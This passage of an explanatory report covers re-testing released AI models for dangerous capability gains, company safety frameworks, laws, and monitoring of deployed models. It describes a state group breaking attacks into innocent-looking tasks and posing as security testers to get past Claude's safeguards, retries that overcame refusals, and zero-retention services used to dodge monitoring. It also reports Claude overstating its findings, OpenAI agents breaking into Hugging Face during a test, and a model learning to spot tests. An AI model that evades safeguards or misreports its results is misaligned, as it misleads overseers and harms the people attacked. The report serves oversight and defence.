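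If a company changes a hosted model without announcing it, testers may measure a real improvement but attribute it to the wrong cause. Running the old setup again helps with this too, because an improved model will usually do better in both setups. An update can also hide a gain. If the company has strengthened its filters, the model may refuse tasks it could do, so testers need a version without those filters to measure its capabilities.

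### Separating the effects of two changes

Several things may have changed by the time a model is re-tested. Suppose an agency has connected a model to its archive, a better scaffold has come out, and the success rate has risen from 20% to 55%. To find out why, the testers need to run the model with the old and new scaffolds, each with and without the archive. The results below are invented.

| | Without the archive | With the archive | Effect of the archive |
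|---|---|---|---|
| Old scaffold | 20% | 25% | +5 points |
| New scaffold | 30% | 55% | +25 points |
| Effect of the new scaffold | +10 points | +30 points | |

The archive adds 5 points in the old scaffold and 25 in the new one. The 20-point difference between those effects is the *interaction*. It is positive, so adding the archive and the new scaffold together raises the score by more than the sum of their separate effects. Perhaps the old scaffold could not search the archive properly.

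With an interaction this large, the archive's share of the total 35-point gain depends on whether the agency adds the archive or the scaffold first. It is 5 points if the archive comes first and 25 if the scaffold does. The interaction can also make an old measurement misleading. An agency that tried its archive with the old scaffold might have concluded that the archive hardly mattered and seen no reason to check again when the new scaffold came out.

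A negative interaction suggests that two additions help the model in some of the same ways. For example, a better scaffold might let the model find in public sources what it used to get from the archive. But a negative interaction can also arise because a score cannot exceed 100%. If the scaffold alone raises a score from 45% to 90%, the archive can add at most 10 more points, however useful it is. Testers should therefore avoid tasks that the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails.

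Connecting a model to an archive usually also gives it a search tool and more text to read, and often a larger token budget. To measure the effect of the relevant records alone, testers can compare the model's performance with the archive to its performance with a decoy of similar size and format that lacks those records, keeping the token budget the same. The improvement over the decoy is the best estimate of what the records add.

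### How many tasks a re-test needs

Even with nothing changed, a model will not get the same score twice. The *standard error* measures how far an estimate typically strays by chance. For the difference between two success rates p₁ and p₂, each measured on n independent tasks, it is:

SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

Suppose the success rate rises from 20% to 30%. With 50 tasks in each condition, the standard error is √[(0.16 + 0.21)/50], or 8.6 percentage points, so the 10-point rise is about 1.2 standard errors. If nothing had changed, chance would produce a difference at least this large, in either direction, about a quarter of the time. With 400 tasks in each condition, the standard error is 3.0 points and the same rise is about 3.3 standard errors, which chance would produce about once in a thousand comparisons.

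Researchers usually treat a difference as real only if it is at least about 2 standard errors. By that rule, testers with 50 tasks per condition would miss a true rise from 20% to 30% about four times out of five. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, they would need about 290 tasks per condition, or almost 1,100 if the true rise were only from 20% to 25%.

A result that is not statistically significant is poor evidence that a model is still safe. With 50 tasks, the 95% confidence interval around a 10-point rise runs from about −7 to +27 points. A developer whose safety margin allows for a gain of 15 points cannot rely on that result, because the data are compatible with a gain of 27. With 400 tasks, the interval runs from about 4 to 16 points, which shows that the gain is real, but the upper end is still slightly above the margin.

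Interactions are harder to measure because they combine the errors of four success rates. In the archive example, the 20-point interaction is only 1.6 standard errors from zero with 50 tasks per combination, but 4.5 with 400.

For many agent tests, 400 tasks per condition is affordable. At $20 per run, the highest rate in the scaffold comparison by Li and colleagues, running 400 tasks in each of four combinations would cost $32,000. But testers rarely have 400 good tasks in the relevant field. Even the AI Security Institute's comparison of hacking ability used only 71. Skilled people need a long time to build a new simulated network, and it is of little use for re-testing once its solution leaks.

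Testers can learn more from a small set of tasks by giving the model the same tasks in both conditions and checking which outcomes change. Suppose that out of 50 tasks, the model gains 6 that it used to fail and loses 1 that it used to solve. If the new scaffold made no difference, each change would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss, and a split at least this uneven would occur 12.5% of the time. With 12 tasks gained and 7 lost, the net rise is also 5 tasks, but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 36% of the time. Pairing therefore helps most when the model's results are stable from run to run. On the hard coding tasks in Liu and Han's study, a median of 13% of outcomes changed when nothing else did. On a set of 50 tasks, that much instability alone would typically move the score by about 5 percentage points.

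Running each task several times reduces this noise, but less than adding the same number of new tasks would, because a model that fails a task once will often fail it again. If testers run 50 tasks eight times each and the correlation between runs of the same task is 0.5, the 400 runs measure the model's general success rate about as precisely as 400/(1 + 7 × 0.5), or 89, independent tasks would. Testers can also record how many steps of a long attack the model completes, which gives more information per run than pass or fail.

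How much evidence testers need depends on what they want to claim. Suppose a model completed a simulated attack in none of ten runs with the old scaffold and in three of ten with the new one. If the scaffold made no difference and three of the twenty runs were going to succeed anyway, all three would be in the new scaffold's group by chance about 11% of the time, so the result is weak evidence that the scaffold caused the improvement. Three genuine successes are still enough to disprove the claim that the model cannot complete the attack.

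Frequent re-testing also raises the risk of false alarms. A tester who runs one comparison a month at the usual 5% significance level has about a 46% chance of at least one false alarm a year, even if the model never gains anything. A second test on fresh tasks removes most false alarms and is worth running before a developer takes any step that is hard to reverse.

### When to test again

The simplest trigger for retesting is a fixed interval. Anthropic originally set an interval of three months. In 2024, it finished one round three days late because its teams were still refining their elicitation, and it then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. If a gain appears at a random time between tests, a six-month interval leaves it undetected for three months on average, compared with six weeks for a three-month interval. But testing more often doesn't help if the testers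 are too rushed to find the gain. It is better to work back from the safety margin when choosing the interval, as in the earlier example, where the developer could defend its claim for three months but not for six.

Retesting on fixed dates is a poor way to catch sudden changes in what a model can do. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers also reassess released models whenever someone discovers a new way to improve their performance. To learn of these discoveries, developers could follow GitHub, social media, new research papers and the leaderboards of agent benchmarks such as Cybench (hacking) and MLE-bench (machine-learning work).

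A jump on a leaderboard needs interpreting before anyone pays for a full re-test. If the new leader uses a newer model, the jump may not be evidence about older ones. A higher score for a model that was already on the board is more useful, particularly on tasks close to the danger in question, but it may also come from a larger budget or leaked tasks. People who improve a system for crime or espionage have no reason to submit it to a leaderboard, so the absence of a jump is weak evidence that nothing has changed.

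Developers know when they are adding a tool or data connection to their own products, so they can re-test the model first. A contract could require customers to report the connections they add, but if a customer connects the model to a secret archive, the customer may be the only one able to run the test.

A developer could also combine these triggers with a small first check. Suppose it runs 50 tasks whenever a notable scaffold appears, and runs a full test if the model solves at least three more tasks than before. If the model's true success rate rose from 20% to 30%, this check would detect the rise about 72% of the time. If the scaffold made no difference, the check would lead to an unnecessary full test about 27% of the time. That rate is reasonable when a full test costs thousands of dollars, but less so when it takes experts several weeks. Scheduled full tests are still necessary to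 find gains that the first check misses and small improvements that add up without any one of them triggering a full test.

### Models that learn or remember

In *continual learning*, a model's parameters change while people use it, so there is no clear line between the version that testers examined and the one in use. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that an evaluation of such a model goes out of date gradually. Its example is a coding assistant that updates its parameters whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Over six months, the assistant might learn how to exploit software flaws from security researchers who discuss them for legitimate reasons. It might also learn to refuse less often, because users who object to a refusal usually have a good reason for their request.

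The argument holds only if ordinary use can meaningfully change a model's dangerous abilities. The essay makes this plausible but gives no measurements. According to the essay, continual learning at scale was still some way off for the most advanced models in January 2026. One obstacle is *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones. Forgetting could make a model less capable in some areas, but it could also erase its safety training, because the same parameters hold both the skills and the safety training.

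The essay proposes setting limits on how far a model may drift from the version that testers examined, and re-testing it automatically when it exceeds them. It acknowledges that nobody has fully developed such a method. How to measure the drift is also unclear. A large change to the parameters might only teach the model a company's coding style, while a smaller one might remove its refusals. Running a fixed set of tasks every week would measure the abilities of interest more directly.

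During continuous testing, a model that learns from every interaction also learns from its tests, and it might come to recognise them and behave more cautiously. Testers could avoid this by testing a copy and then deleting it. If the model can learn during a long task, the copy should be able to do so too, or the test will understate what the model can achieve. If every customer's version learns separately, testers will have to choose which versions to examine.

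The essay excludes models that keep notes or look up documents, since their parameters stay the same and someone can delete a harmful document. That distinction makes sense for undoing a change, but it matters less for measuring capability. An agent that has spent six months recording a network's layout, the commands that failed and the passwords it found may be able to break in where a fresh copy would fail. Testing only a snapshot of the parameters would miss this. Testers should also save the memory and run the same tasks with it full and with it empty. If the scaffold has changed too, they should run both versions of the test on the old and new scaffolds.

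### What companies have promised

In December 2025, the research organisation SaferAI compared the published safety frameworks of 12 AI companies. Its paper, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored each framework on 65 criteria, several of which concern what happens after a model is first tested.

| What the framework should contain | Highest scores | The rest |
|---|---|---|
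| How often the company tests its models | Anthropic 100%, Naver 90% | Seven companies at 10% or below |
| How later enhancements affect the assessment | Anthropic and Microsoft 50% | Seven companies at 10% or below |
| A process for finding new kinds of risk after release | Meta and Cohere 50% | Nine companies at 10% or below |
| A commitment to stop if safeguards fall short | Four companies at 50% | Eight companies at 25% or below |

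The scores measure what companies wrote, and a company may do more or less than that. Most companies had not committed to a regular schedule of tests or explained how they would account for later scaffolds and fine-tuning. Microsoft came closest to promising the kind of re-test described here. It said it would re-evaluate its models at least every six months to account for progress in fine-tuning and tools. Anthropic promised to consider widely accessible enhancements, which by definition exclude restricted assets.

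Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July 2026 and was still the newest version Anthropic listed in early December. Under this policy, the company publishes a *Risk Report* every three to six months covering all its publicly available models, with evidence about what each can do, so it has a regular occasion to re-examine old models. But the policy does not explicitly require the company to repeat earlier tests with the latest scaffolds. It requires an extra analysis between reports when the company releases a significantly more capable model, or when a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. A new public scaffold for an existing model does not by itself require one.

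A scheduled review can change a risk rating. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reported that in August Anthropic raised its rating for a risk category that includes models tampering with an organisation's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low". The company cited recent security incidents involving its models, so the change was not based only on repeated capability tests.

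OpenAI's main document is its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets capability thresholds for severe risks. In August 2026, Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework. One reason was that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. Another was that an unreleased model, Astra, was approaching the framework's *Critical* threshold for hacking.

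At the time of the SaferAI comparison, Google DeepMind's framework allowed for changes after release but set no schedule for retesting safeguards. Under the framework, safety cases and mitigations "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring", which leaves the company to decide when an update is necessary. In a paper, some of its own researchers (Goemans and colleagues) go further and call for exploring continuous monitoring.

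### What the law adds

Laws in Europe and the United States now refer to these frameworks. The EU's AI Act places legal duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, who can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets the Code's criteria for risk management. The Code also requires *post-market monitoring*, meaning that developers must keep watching for risks after release.

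California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish their frameworks. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53*, they must also report critical safety incidents and, before releasing a powerful new model, publish a summary of their risk assessments. That summary describes the model at release, so it does not show what the model can do a year later. New York has passed its own law, the RAISE Act, which GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* lists with SB 53 and the EU's act among the laws that build on company frameworks.

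SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework, though the SaferAI comparison notes that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The threat of a fine strengthens a promise to re-test, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less, since a developer that sets no testing interval cannot miss one. A developer that commits to testing every three months and finishes three days late, as Anthropic did before the law existed, could in principle be fined.

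Companies can also keep their legal commitments separate from their voluntary ones. Anthropic says it will use other documents to cover legal requirements that differ from its policy, and it has published a compliance framework for SB 53. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a *Frontier Governance Framework* for the Californian and European rules. The company kept the Preparedness Framework as its foundation and noted that some of its internal practices go beyond the law. A commitment to re-test found only in a voluntary policy may therefore be much harder to enforce than one in a legally required framework.

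### Responding to a gain in a hosted model

When a re-test shows that a hosted model has crossed a threshold, the developer can limit its use while checking the result, because it still controls the computers that run the model. For example, it can lower the token budget for each task, turn off a tool or restrict certain requests to verified customers. These limits work best when they suit the type of gain. A lower token budget helps against an inference gain, although a determined user may split the work between several accounts. A lower budget does little against a user with a secret archive who needs only a short answer.

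The developer can also strengthen its safeguards. Anthropic's protections for models that could help someone make a biological weapon include *classifiers* (separate programs that screen requests and answers) and exemptions for trusted users. Stronger safeguards let the developer keep offering the model for ordinary work. They don't change what the model can do, so the argument for safety now depends on the classifiers, and the developer has to test whether attackers can get around them. An earlier edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required a follow-up capability assessment whenever the company moved a model to stronger safeguards, to check whether the model needed even stronger ones.

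Developers often have to act before the evidence is complete. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. After more evaluations, it concluded on 1 September that the model had. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, this means Astra, "with the right tools and access", can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had not yet released the model, so it could prepare stronger safeguards during those weeks. If the model had already been released, customers would have been using it in the meantime.

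Withdrawing a released model is the most complete response, but developers have made few clear promises about it. In the SaferAI comparison, OpenAI had committed to halting further development at the highest thresholds but did not address withdrawal. Anthropic mentioned withdrawal as a last resort, and xAI wrote only that it "may" temporarily shut a system down. According to GovAI, Anthropic's original policy committed it to pausing development and deployment if it lacked adequate safeguards for the next level of capability. Anthropic's 2026 policy separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow on its own.

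Anthropic's reason is that if careful developers stop while others continue, those with the weakest protections will set the pace. Similarly, if attackers can switch to an equally capable model from another company, withdrawing a model greatly disrupts legitimate users and may prevent little harm. But this depends on whether the other model is equally capable in the setup that produced the gain. Retesting one model does not establish that. Developers could find out by testing competing models with the same scaffold. Anthropic's policy requires approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, when such a comparison plays a major role in a decision to go ahead.

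### Why open-weight models are different

Re-testing works as a safeguard only if the developer can act on the result. Redwood Research's proposal for periodic tests depends on this condition, which holds as long as the AI software remains secure on the developer's servers. The developer of an open-weight model cannot limit the use of downloaded copies or add classifiers to them that users can't remove. The same is true of stolen copies of a hosted model.

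A positive result still has some uses. The developer can warn the makers of vulnerable software, share the finding with governments and hold back the details of a technique that few people know. Companies that run open-weight models for paying customers could screen requests, although users with suitable hardware can avoid this by running the model themselves. Goemans and colleagues also recommend measures that do not depend on controlling the model, such as having suppliers of synthetic DNA screen their orders. These measures work whichever model an attacker uses, but may take much longer to put in place than a limit on a hosted service.

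The result can also inform the decision about the next release. If a scaffold published six months after release doubles an open-weight model's score, the developer has good reason to allow for a similar gain before releasing another such model. The safety margin has to cover the years in which people may keep using the weights. Redwood Research doubts that any group of testers can substitute for the whole machine-learning research community over such a period.

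## Watching how released models are used

Testers can re-test a model only in setups that they have thought of and can build. Users try many more, and a developer can use the traces they leave to see what its model does outside the laboratory. In a study for NIST, the US standards agency, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) examined how well such monitoring works. NIST published it as *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4). The researchers reviewed 87 papers and drew on workshops in spring 2025 with staff from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 outside experts. The study collects opinions and doesn't measure how often monitoring fails, but it describes in detail what practitioners lack.

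### Misuse and capability

*Misuse monitoring* is the search for people who are trying to do harm, while *capability monitoring* is the search for tasks at which a model used to fail and now succeeds. If a criminal asks a model to break into a bank's network and gets code that doesn't work, the developer has found misuse but no gain in capability. Now suppose a security firm builds a scaffold that finds flaws in the firm's own software that every earlier scaffold missed. Nobody has misused the model, but it can now do more, and an attacker who copied the scaffold would benefit too. A developer that looks only for malicious users would miss this gain.

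Current monitoring practice has no obvious place for capability gains. Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories. A model that unexpectedly gets better doesn't fit well into security, which covers attacks and misuse, or functionality, which covers whether a system still works as intended. On functionality, practitioners worried mainly about performance getting worse.

### What a capability signal looks like

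To recognise a capability gain from usage records, an analyst needs to know what the user asked for, whether the model did it, how often it managed such tasks before, and what setup it ran in. Practitioners at the workshops said they lacked baselines and thresholds for deciding when a change requires action. Analysts often can't tell whether the model succeeded, especially in fields such as biology, where checking its advice takes laboratory work.

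An overall success rate can fall while a model improves. Suppose 80% of requests are easy and 20% are hard, and the model succeeds at 90% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones, for an overall rate of 76%. A new scaffold then raises its success on hard requests to 30%, and users respond by submitting more hard requests, until these make up 40% of the total. The overall rate falls to 66%. To see the gain, an analyst has to compare success rates on the same kind of request over time.

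Usage figures also can't replace a controlled test. METR estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person about 2 hours. Anthropic (2026) looked for the same 50% point in usage records from November 2025, when most of the sampled conversations used that model. It found that point at about 3.5 hours for requests sent through its API, the interface that customers' own programs use, and at about 19 hours in its chat product. Users split long tasks into steps, correct the model along the way, and choose tasks they expect it to complete. Claude also judged whether it had succeeded. A developer can sensibly compare such figures only with earlier figures from the same product.

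Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) offers a more promising signal. The company measured the length of each turn, meaning how long its coding agent, Claude Code, works before it stops. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It rose smoothly, with no jumps when new models came out, so better models are probably not the whole explanation. Improvements to the system around the model would produce this pattern, but so would users trusting the agent to run for longer. The figure fell somewhat after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling. Longer turns also don't necessarily mean that the agent succeeded.

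Users' skill matters as well. According to PPC Land, a report by Anthropic (2026) on a million conversations from February 2026 found that people who had used Claude for six months or more succeeded more often than newer users, even after the analysts accounted for the task and the model. Experienced users may write better prompts, which would be a systems gain. But people who got poor results may have stopped using Claude, which would also raise the success rate of those who stayed.

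### Where the evidence comes from

| Source | Inference gain | Systems gain | Asset gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage logs | Yes, because the provider can count tokens | Partly, and best in the provider's own products | Only if the asset shows up in requests |
| Threat intelligence reports | Sometimes | Yes, if investigators can reconstruct the scaffold | Occasionally, by accident |
| Incident reports | Rarely | Sometimes, after the harm | Rarely |
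| Public code, papers and leaderboards | Yes, if the entry states its budget | Yes | No |
| Reports from business customers | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the customer holds the asset and may share the result |
| Computing patterns at cloud providers | Yes, if the use is unusual enough | No | No |

**Usage logs.** Companies can analyse logs without having staff read them. In Anthropic's method, a model answers a fixed set of questions about each conversation or action, such as how risky it was. Software then groups similar records and drops any group with too few records or customers. Analysts see common patterns, and users keep some privacy. But dropping small groups also hides a capability gain that only one customer has achieved.

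The logs also cover only part of a customer's system. Anthropic can follow a whole session in Claude Code, but it cannot reliably link separate API requests made by the same agent. In a sample of almost a million actions by customers' agents, Anthropic could not tell whether financial trades were real, and it believed that many apparent data thefts were tests.

**Incident reports.** The OECD, the Partnership on AI and MIT all run public databases of AI incidents, each with its own criteria. Workshop participants thought incident monitoring relied too heavily on news coverage, and some did not know where to report a model's behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. These databases record harms and failures, so a new ability that has not yet hurt anyone is unlikely to appear in them.

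**Public code, papers and leaderboards** are the best source on capability gains from the systems built around a model, because people who publish a scaffold usually explain how it works. They show what is possible, but not who is using these methods. They can also trigger a re-test.

**Business customers** use models with scaffolds and data that the developer never sees, so the developer learns about this use only if customers monitor it and report what they find. Rao and colleagues explain that customers may not do so because much of the information is proprietary, they have little incentive to report incidents, and promises to their own clients may prevent them from sharing logs. A useful report could still be very short, such as two scores on the same tasks, from before and after the customer connected its archive to the model.

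**Cloud providers** rent out the computers on which many models run. Goemans and colleagues describe three things providers could do: check customers' identities, scan some activity for signs of misuse, or look for unusual surges in computing. Only surges bear directly on capability, and Goemans and colleagues doubt that dangerous use would stand out. The low price of a simulated attack supports that doubt. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, a simulated network attack that used 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and about $1.19 with the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro. An ordinary software company could spend more than that in a day. Goemans and colleagues suggest combining signals, so that a provider would inspect records only if a surge coincided with suspicious content and the customer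 had no verified reason for the surge.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

*Threat intelligence* is the investigation of particular attackers. It produced the best-known evidence of a capability gain in real use, which Anthropic published in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025). The company detected the campaign in mid-September and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. Over the ten days after detecting the campaign, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them and notified the affected organisations.

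The group had built a scaffold around Claude Code that divided each attack into small technical tasks. Each task looked legitimate on its own, and the operators told Claude that they worked for security firms testing their clients' defences. Anthropic eventually detected the group through misuse monitoring because the activity was sustained, and learned what the system could do during the investigation that followed.

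Anthropic estimated from the volume and speed of requests that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work on its own. People chose the targets and approved the major steps. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours to find and exploit a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result. In attacks Anthropic had reported a few months earlier, people directed the work much more closely.

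The break-ins are strong evidence of what this system could do, but weaker evidence of how much the scaffold added. The group relied mostly on free, widely available tools and wrote software to connect them to Claude, which suggests a systems gain. But Anthropic did not say which versions of Claude the group used, so a better model may explain some of the change since the earlier attacks. Claude overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. Because Anthropic gave no start date for the campaign, outsiders can't work out how long it went unnoticed.

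*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) compared the group with other attackers whose accounts Anthropic had banned. The group used 30 attack techniques from a standard catalogue. Dozens of attackers whom Anthropic rated as medium risk used about as many, but the group received the highest possible risk score because its scaffold linked the techniques into a largely automatic operation. The catalogue has no entry for this kind of automation, so an analyst who only counted techniques would have missed the gain in capability.

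### Disclosures in 2026

Guru and colleagues examined 832 banned accounts from March 2025 to March 2026. They rated 33% as medium risk or higher in the first half of that year and 56% in the second. Attackers increasingly asked for help inside networks they had already entered, instead of only preparing tools beforehand. The rise in risk ratings doesn't measure capability alone. Better detection may have contributed, as Guru and colleagues acknowledge, and Anthropic released stronger models during the year.

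Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Three of them show what small or well-organised groups achieved:

- One French-speaking activist targeted 42 organisations, mostly connected with European politics, and got inside at least 14.
- A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates set up automated research into software flaws. One of its workflows produced more than a dozen possible unknown flaws in network equipment in a month.
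- An espionage operation with apparent links to the Russian state used agents to check whether security products had detected its malicious software, and to rebuild the software until they no longer did.

Anthropic concluded that the way of working it saw in the 2025 campaign had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, partly because anyone can download software that does much the same job. This supports the view that systems gains spread quickly. The attackers used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, but none used its strongest models. Anthropic also found that no operation depended on an entirely new technique. The cases are therefore stronger evidence that attacks have become cheaper and need fewer people, and weaker evidence that the most skilled attackers can now do something new. The company selected its most notable cases, so they don't show how common such operations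 are.

The same publication also covers biological research, where the evidence of capability is much thinner. One researcher spent several weeks using Claude to plan experiments on avian influenza. Anthropic's safety classifiers blocked the riskiest requests on its stronger models, so the researcher used weaker ones. The company judged that these gave limited help, mostly clerical. From the conversations, the laboratory appeared to have samples of the virus, which would be a restricted asset, but Anthropic had no way to measure how much a stronger model would help a laboratory that had them.

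### One real alert in a thousand

Investigators have to find such cases among a huge number of harmless conversations. Suppose one conversation in a million is relevant, and a classifier flags 99% of the relevant conversations and 0.1% of the others. The chance that a flagged conversation is relevant is:

(0.000001 × 0.99) / (0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.999999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.001

Of a billion conversations, 1,000 are relevant. The classifier catches 990 of them but also raises about a million false alarms, so about one alert in a thousand is real. At five minutes per alert, checking them all would take one person about 40 years of full-time work.

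Counting alerts does not reveal a trend either. If the number of relevant conversations doubled, the classifier would raise 990 more alerts. But the number of false alarms would vary by about 1,000 by chance, and a rise in the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.101% would add 10,000. To find out whether dangerous successes are becoming more common, a developer has to check a sample of the alerts. In a sample of 10,000, it should find about 10 relevant conversations before the doubling and about 20 after.

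If a second classifier with the same accuracy made mistakes independently of the first, about half of the conversations flagged by both would be relevant. In practice, both are likely to wrongly flag the same harmless conversations, such as a student's questions about a famous computer virus. If the second classifier also flagged 10% of the first one's false alarms, only about one in a hundred of the conversations flagged by both would be relevant.

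Screening whole accounts can work better than screening conversations. It would suit a case like the espionage campaign, in which the tasks looked suspicious only when seen together. If one account in 10,000 is relevant and account screening is as accurate as conversation screening, about 9% of alerts are real.

Capability monitoring has an advantage here because one confirmed success can establish a gain, so the developer doesn't need to catch every case. The developer can look where success is most likely, for example among verified security firms that use the model to search for flaws. If one in a hundred of those firms' conversations shows the ability, about 91% of alerts are correct. But this approach works only if the firms' setups are as good as the attackers'.

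### Where developers cannot look

All these calculations hold only if the developer can see the conversations, which it can't for many restricted assets. When an agency runs a model on an isolated network, only the agency can keep and study the logs. One participant in the NIST workshops asked how anyone could monitor a system in such a network, and Rao and colleagues list this problem among the barriers to monitoring.

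Some business contracts provide for *zero data retention*, meaning the provider does not store the customer's requests or the model's answers. This protects trade secrets and patients' records, but it can also help people avoid scrutiny. In May 2026, one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could have made a virus more dangerous. Investigators traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists, some linked to military institutions, and that used a zero-retention service to hide their conversations. Anthropic banned the accounts it found, but the platform's operator was back within days, and the scientists kept reaching Claude through companies with zero-retention agreements. The operator also switched to more permissive models for requests that Claude would refuse.

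Under a contract that forbids storing conversations, a classifier can still check each request as it arrives. But analysts can't compare this month's successes with last year's, or search old conversations once they know what to look for.

Stolen access keys can also hide who is using a model. The activist who attacked European political organisations spent a month using keys stolen from other customers, so the requests appeared to come from those customers. A developer watching for capability gains would have attributed any gains to the wrong users and setups.

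Nobody but the user can watch an open-weight model running on private computers. Such a model can also gain abilities by training on a monitored model's answers. Anthropic says that operators linked to the Chinese company Alibaba collected more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 and used such material to train Alibaba's Qwen models. Anthropic's research found that a model trained on another model's answers can come closer to dangerous abilities even if few of the answers concern dangerous subjects. The original model's safeguards do not carry over. If the new model's developer publishes the weights, the original developer cannot monitor how people use the copied abilities.

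### How far open-weight models trail

The AI Security Institute estimated how long hacking abilities take to reach open-weight models, which anyone can run privately. In July 2026, it found that leading open-weight models performed about as well as the best closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

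The strongest open-weight model in the study was GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. On 70 short hacking tasks, it matched Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers the longer attacks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller. The models' safeguards barely hindered the testing. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by retrying a few times.

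Estimates of how far open-weight models lag in general ability vary with the test. Epoch AI put the average lag since January 2026 at 4 months on its combined index. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public ones but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Leaked public tasks may make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are. AISI warns that its figures do not predict how soon open-weight models will match the large jump in hacking ability that closed models made in April 2026.

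The lag gives defenders some time to act on what monitoring of closed models reveals. If a new scaffold enables a closed model to break into well-protected networks, someone may be able to do something similar about half a year later with an open-weight model, whose use no developer can see. Slow publication leaves defenders less time to prepare. Anthropic took about two months to publish the 2025 espionage case, and its September 2026 publication included activity from as early as December 2025. The company shared information with authorities and industry partners sooner, but most defenders had to wait for publication.

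The lag gives no such warning about asset gains, because AISI compared models that had the same public tools and data. An open-weight model that a ministry has supplemented with secret records might already outperform every closed model on the tasks those records cover.

### Privacy

Monitoring can expose private information about people who have done nothing wrong. Some users discuss their health or work secrets with a model, and the literature reviewed by Rao and colleagues gives therapy apps as an example. Even with names removed, the times and details of an agent's actions can identify its user. Sharing logs with another company or a public database may be illegal without the user's consent. Critics have argued that identity checks at cloud providers conflict with privacy rules.

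Studying groups of conversations instead of individual ones answers much of this objection when the purpose is to follow broad trends. But it is a poor way to find a rare gain, because the groups have to be large enough to hide each person. Goemans and colleagues propose keeping and inspecting logs only when a highly precise filter has flagged them. That precision is hard to reach. With the classifier in the base-rate example, 999 of every 1,000 conversations that staff opened would be innocent.

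Anthropic argues that some data retention is necessary in advanced biology. The same request can help someone develop a vaccine or a weapon, and a classifier can't reliably identify the user's intent, so the company wants to verify who its users are and keep enough records to detect misuse. It adds that researchers sometimes reveal secrets in their conversations that could help governments prepare for biological threats. This benefits defence, but it also strengthens the objection, because a private company would be collecting other people's scientific secrets and deciding when to pass them on.

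Capability monitoring can avoid part of this conflict, because a developer can learn that a setup has crossed a threshold without learning who built it or why. Security firms and laboratories could agree to closer monitoring in return for access to stronger models. Holders of restricted assets could report only their scores. Neither arrangement would detect a group that hides its work, so they can't replace misuse monitoring. A developer that receives only a score also has to trust the customer who measured it.

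## When a result from one setup holds in another

Suppose an agency reports that a released model, when connected to the agency's secret records, broke into 60 of 100 practice networks. The model's developer wants to know what this result means for the thousands of other systems that run the same model. *Transfer* is whether a result found in one setup also holds in another. It is hardest to judge for a *bespoke setup*, a test or deployment built for one purpose with a combination of tools, data and access that others do not share.

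### Existence, rate and harm

Asking whether a result transfers can mean asking whether the capability exists in another setup, how often attempts to use it succeed there, or whether it leads to harm. These questions need different evidence.

One genuine success shows that the capability also exists in any other setup that has everything the success relied on. The agency's result therefore applies to a thief who steals both the records and the software, but not to a hacker who has only the model.

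An AI system's success rate depends on its targets. A system that breaks into 60% of practice networks might break into 5% or 95% of hospital networks, depending on how the two groups differ.

Harm also depends on people's choices. A simple estimate of harm is the number of attempts, times the success rate against the targets attackers choose, times the average damage per success. If nobody who has the capability wants to attack a hospital, the expected harm to hospitals is zero at any success rate.

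A failure in one setup holds only in weaker setups, as in the inability argument, but one custom setup is rarely weaker or stronger than another in every respect. One agency may have better records and another a better test range, so a success or failure in one agency's setup doesn't automatically hold in the other's.

### Are restricted assets too unusual to generalise from?

Goemans and colleagues warn that results from restricted assets are hard to generalise because each asset is so unusual. Their argument seems to depend on three premises.

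1. Restricted assets differ from one another in ways that affect how much they help a model.
2. A result from one asset holds for another only if the two are alike in those ways.
3. People who do not hold both assets cannot tell how alike they are.

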